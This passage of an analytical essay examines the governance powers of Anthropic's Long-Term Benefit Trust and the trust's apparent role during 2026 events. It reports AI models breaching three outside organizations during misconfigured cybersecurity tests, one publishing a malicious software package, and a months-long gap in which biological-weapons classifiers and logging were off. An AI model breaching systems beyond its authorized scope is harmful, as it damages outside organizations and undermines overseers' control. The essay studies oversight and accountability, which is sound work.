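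As Morley and colleagues described the trust agreement, only the company and certain long-term stockholders can bring such a case. The stockholders must have held enough of Anthropic's equity, but Morley and colleagues didn't mention a voting requirement, so a large investor without voting stock might qualify. Amazon is one possible example, since thezvi lists it among the holders of non-voting Class N stock and Rijo reports that it has capped its stake at 12%.

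Stein-Perlman first worried that this right could be a loophole for undermining the trust. He later wrote that someone independent had told him it was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trust broke its rules, though he had not verified this.

That makes bad-faith lawsuits less worrying, but stockholders could still dispute whether the trustees had met their duty to balance profit against other interests. If the trustees used their directors to delay a valuable model, stockholders could claim that the trustees had ignored profit altogether. The trustees would have a good defense if they had documented the danger and considered the cost of the delay.

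A failure in the other direction is much less likely to reach a court. If the trustees approved a risk report without reading it, members of the public who might be harmed could not sue them under this rule. Executives who wanted the release and investors who expected to profit from it would have little reason to sue.

As a stockholder, the trust could bring a legal challenge to a charter amendment that Anthropic made without a required Class T vote. It would have a much weaker case if stockholders had changed the trust agreement through the agreement's own procedure.

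### The argument that the trust is powerless

Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (May 2024) argued that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to change or abolish the trust. Stockholders could do this with a supermajority, but Anthropic would not disclose how large it had to be. Even if they never used this power, trustees who feared losing their position might avoid doing anything stockholders disliked.

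He also argued that Anthropic could publish a few percentages with almost no downside, so its refusal suggested that the details would look bad. He proposed that an outside auditor could at least read the trust agreement and publish an opinion. He accepted that other groups might need some control over the trust, and did not claim that it should have as much power as possible.

Anthropic's leaders defended the structure in TIME that month. Dario Amodei said its "checks and balances" made a crisis like OpenAI's much less likely. Brian Israel, the general counsel, confirmed when the trust would gain its second and third board seats. Anthropic also announced that the trust had elected Kreps, which answered Stein-Perlman's complaint that nobody knew whether it had elected anyone. Amodei's remark did not address Stein-Perlman's main concern, that stockholders could override the trust, because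 such an override could itself be one of those checks.

Later evidence has weakened some of his argument. Google and Amazon turned out not to hold voting shares, so they could not have provided the votes he feared. The charter's thresholds also became public, and he tentatively concluded that they were reasonable. His inference from secrecy now looks weaker, because at least some of the details Anthropic had not publicized were better than he had expected. The main exception is the simple majorities allowed until November 2025.

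His point about deterrence still holds, and the listing may have strengthened it. Before the listing, the founders generally needed investors' support to override the trust, and investors might have hesitated to join a public fight. On thezvi's reading, the founders now need only the support of employees, whom they can call to a meeting the same day. A trustee considering removing a director would have to estimate how those employees would vote.

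The strength of this override threat depends on what the trust agreement requires. If an override needs a large majority of Class E votes and several months' notice, the trustees could act and then explain their decision to employees before the vote. If a bare majority can override them by written consent, they might lose their powers before a director they had just appointed attended a meeting.

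## What the public record shows the trust doing in 2026

Most of the trust's known actions in 2026 were appointments. It appointed Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan to Anthropic's board, and Cuéllar, Bernanke and Stubbs became trustees. When Narasimhan joined in April, Shah said in Anthropic's announcement that the trust's role was to appoint directors who would balance the company's commitments to stockholders with its mission. Anthropic has also claimed a broader role for the trust, writing that it has provided "impartial oversight" of the company's progress on that mission since early in the company's history. When Bernanke joined in July, Anthropic said the trustees advise on critical decisions, especially those about AI's risks.

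The trustees could have done this broader job on at least three occasions in 2026. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, its models broke into other organizations' systems during tests, and it published a report on how well it was serving the public.

### Dropping the commitment to pause

Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February under the old policy's rules for making changes, which required the board to consult the trust but not to get its agreement. The trust had three members at the time.

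Explaining the change to TIME, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026) discusses the interview. It describes his reasoning as sound, and as worrying for that reason, because Anthropic gave up its most important promise without anyone having to lie or force the company to do so.

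The blog also notes that Anthropic closed a $30 billion funding round on 12 February, 12 days before the new policy took effect. It does not claim that the money caused the change, and the dates alone can't show that it did. But a company with a good argument for loosening a promise, and a lot to gain from doing so, needs advice from people without a financial stake.

A trustee could have asked why the old policy wasn't flexible enough, since Version 2's footnote on competitors already offered a possible exception. Kaplan's argument seems to support using that exception once it applied, but doesn't obviously require removing the commitment in advance. Anthropic had other reasons for the change, so it may have had a good answer.

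It is unconfirmed whether the board consulted the trustees, as the policy required, or what they advised. If the trustees were uneasy about the change, they may have asked for the trust's new power over marginal-risk arguments in return, but Anthropic could just as easily have offered it without being asked.

### The breaches during cybersecurity tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a model it used only internally had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, some of them as early as April. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

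From 29 April, the trustees had a right to regular briefings, but the policy set no deadline for telling them about an incident. They would also have received the August risk report, which took the breaches into account, but Anthropic published it two weeks after disclosing them publicly. Anthropic could therefore have kept to the policy even if the trustees first read about the breaches in the news. The dates when Anthropic discovered the breaches and when it told the board and the trust are unconfirmed.

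Anthropic's public explanations of the breaches also gave the trustees reason to ask questions. In a letter, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of "misaligned goals". Nathan Calvin, in criticisms relayed by thezvi, objected to the letter and said the company later retreated from this position. In the risk report, Anthropic cited the incidents as its reason for raising its misalignment rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). But it added that its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, and that it had raised the rating because of uncertainty.

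Senior people at Anthropic disagreed about raising the rating. The public learned this from Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, which Anthropic published with the report. The trustees should have learned it from the internal feedback on the report, but only if the people who disagreed put their arguments in writing.

On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations. For several weeks it had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models learn by trial and error. These pauses are evidence that Anthropic will stop some work after a serious failure, but any part the board or the trust had in them is unconfirmed. The executives did not need the trust's approval to pause. When Anthropic listed in November, Dario Amodei promised to take "as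 long as is necessary" over training and releasing models, according to Hindustan Times. As reported, that promise includes no role for the trust.

### The gap in the classifiers

The trustees could have known more than the public for much longer in the case of the classifier gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so finding a dangerous conversation later required going back to the raw transcripts.

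Anthropic eventually used a Claude model to search those transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clear misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but said it now considered other undiscovered problems of this kind more likely.

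In a separate incident, a few contractors used a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of the incident through an outside tip that April and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took the model's weights or customers' data.

The public learned of both problems on 14 August, about four months after Anthropic began dealing with them. The date the trustees learned of them is unconfirmed. A trustee who knew in May could have asked, before Anthropic made its Mythos-class models generally available in June, whether any other system was running without its classifiers.

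These incidents also gave the trust a reason to request an outside review of the risk report. In its review, Claude criticized Anthropic for removing an entire incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, and argued that the company could have published a less specific version. Outside reviewers requested by the trust would have to judge whether such redactions were reasonable. But within days of the report's publication, The Next Web wrote, without giving a source, that the trust "has not asked for" an outside audit. If that was right, the trustees may have needed more time to read the report.

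METR later published its reviews of two sections. Anthropic kept a right to veto the review of the misalignment section, so the trust probably did not request that one. It is unconfirmed who asked for the review of the automated research section.

### The Public Benefit Report

In October 2026, Anthropic published a commentary from the trust at the end of its *2026 Public Benefit Report*, the company's assessment of how well it is fulfilling its charter. According to Davis in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, Daniela Amodei posted her foreword to the report on LinkedIn on 21 October, five days before Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly. Anthropic plans to publish such a report every year, twice as often as Delaware law requires.

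The report measures the company's progress toward five goals, which Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* page lists as "pillars":

1. The technical problems of AI safety are solved.
2. Developers everywhere follow safe practices, and the law backs them up.
3. AI strengthens democracy and global stability.
4. AI expands prosperity and human flourishing.
5. Everyone shares in AI's benefits.

Davis notes that Evan Hubinger, a team lead at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

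In the foreword, Amodei wrote that she wouldn't expect anyone to take Anthropic's progress "on faith". She first gave examples of benefits: Claude designed new proteins of a kind used in medicines, and security specialists used it to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. She also acknowledged that people could use the same abilities to build biological weapons or attack computer systems.

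Anthropic chose the goals and judged its own progress toward them. Experts told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Boston 25 News, that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not ask the right questions about it. The trustees are well placed to ask those questions, since most built their careers outside Silicon Valley. They could say, for example, that a goal is too vague for anyone to tell whether the company met it, or that the company counted the flaws Claude found but not the organizations Claude breached.

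The trust's commentary starts on page 17 and the appendix on page 19, so the commentary is at most two pages long. The trustees could use that space to object to an assessment or write about their access to information, but two pages is too short to document a year of requests and answers.

The weight readers can give the commentary also depends on how independently the trustees wrote it. METR disclosed Anthropic's control over METR's misalignment review, and readers need the same disclosure about the trust's commentary. Two of the four trustees were also new. Stubbs joined on 21 October, as CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported. Amodei posted the foreword the same day.

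### What is known in each case

The table treats the breaches and the classifier gap as one case, because the trustees had the same rights to information about both.

| Case | What the trust was entitled to know | What it is known to have received, and when | What it is known to have done | Undisclosed or unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3.0 of the policy, February | The proposed changes, because the board had to consult the trust | Nothing confirmed | Nothing confirmed | Whether and when the board consulted the trust, and what the trustees advised |
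| Breaches and classifier gap, April to August | Regular briefings, the August risk report with internal feedback, and answers to its requests | Nothing confirmed beyond what Anthropic made public on 30 July and 14 August | Reportedly had not requested an outside audit by mid-August | When Anthropic told the board and the trust, whether they had a part in the pauses, and whether the trust requested a review later |
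| Public Benefit Report, October | Anthropic's statement to stockholders, and anything else it reasonably asked for | Nothing confirmed beyond the public report | Contributed a closing commentary | What evidence the trustees saw, and whether Anthropic could edit the commentary |

### Why the trust's silence proves little

An active trust could have produced almost the same public record. Suppose the trustees heard about the breaches in July and persuaded Dario Amodei to pause the riskiest training. The public would see only Anthropic's announcement of the pause. It would see the same announcement if that was how the trustees first learned of the pause.

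Outsiders can learn little from public silence unless they would expect an active trust to leave a public trace. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the trust is active, and that an inactive trust would never leave a trace. If an active trust would leave no trace 95% of the time, silence lowers that chance only to about 49%. If an active trust would leave a trace half the time, silence lowers it to about 33%.

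The trust has little obligation to speak publicly, and according to loops, it doesn't have to make any public filings. The trustees also have good reasons to keep their advice private, since executives may tell them less if they expect it to become public. They had another reason for caution in the months before the listing, because American securities law restricts what a company can say publicly while it prepares to sell shares.

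Fear of losing their powers could also keep trustees quiet. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School thinks founders and employees could ally against the trust in a dispute over delaying a model. However, NPR reports that dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of stockholders with voting rights. If that is correct, any one co-founder could block this, although smaller changes to the trust's powers might need less support.

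Anthropic's claim that the trust has provided "impartial oversight" may be true, but outsiders would need at least one example to check it. In 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic for not publicly showing that the trust could do anything stockholders didn't like. The 2026 appointments don't show this either, because investors would probably have welcomed a former Microsoft finance chief and the head of a large drug company.

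The trustees could publish more and still keep advice private. The Federal Reserve, which Bernanke used to chair, publishes minutes of its interest rate meetings after three weeks and full transcripts after about five years. The trust could publish even less than that, such as a yearly count of the outside reviews it requested, and outsiders would learn something even if the count were zero.

The listing may bring out more information about Anthropic itself. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told the Associated Press that public companies face many more questions and answer them partly to build trust with investors. Investors can ask Anthropic when it told the trustees about an incident, but the trustees don't have to answer.

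### What trustees have said about being informed

In Anthropic's 2026 announcements, the trustees do not say whether the company told them what they needed to know, or whether it told them in time.

Former trustees may still owe the company confidentiality, even if they seem freer to talk, and Cuéllar now works for it. A general assurance from any of them would have limited value, because trustees can't easily know what the company hasn't told them. Dates would be more useful, because if a trustee said when the trust first heard about the classifier gap, outsiders could compare that date with April, when Anthropic began to deal with it, and with 14 August, when the public found out.
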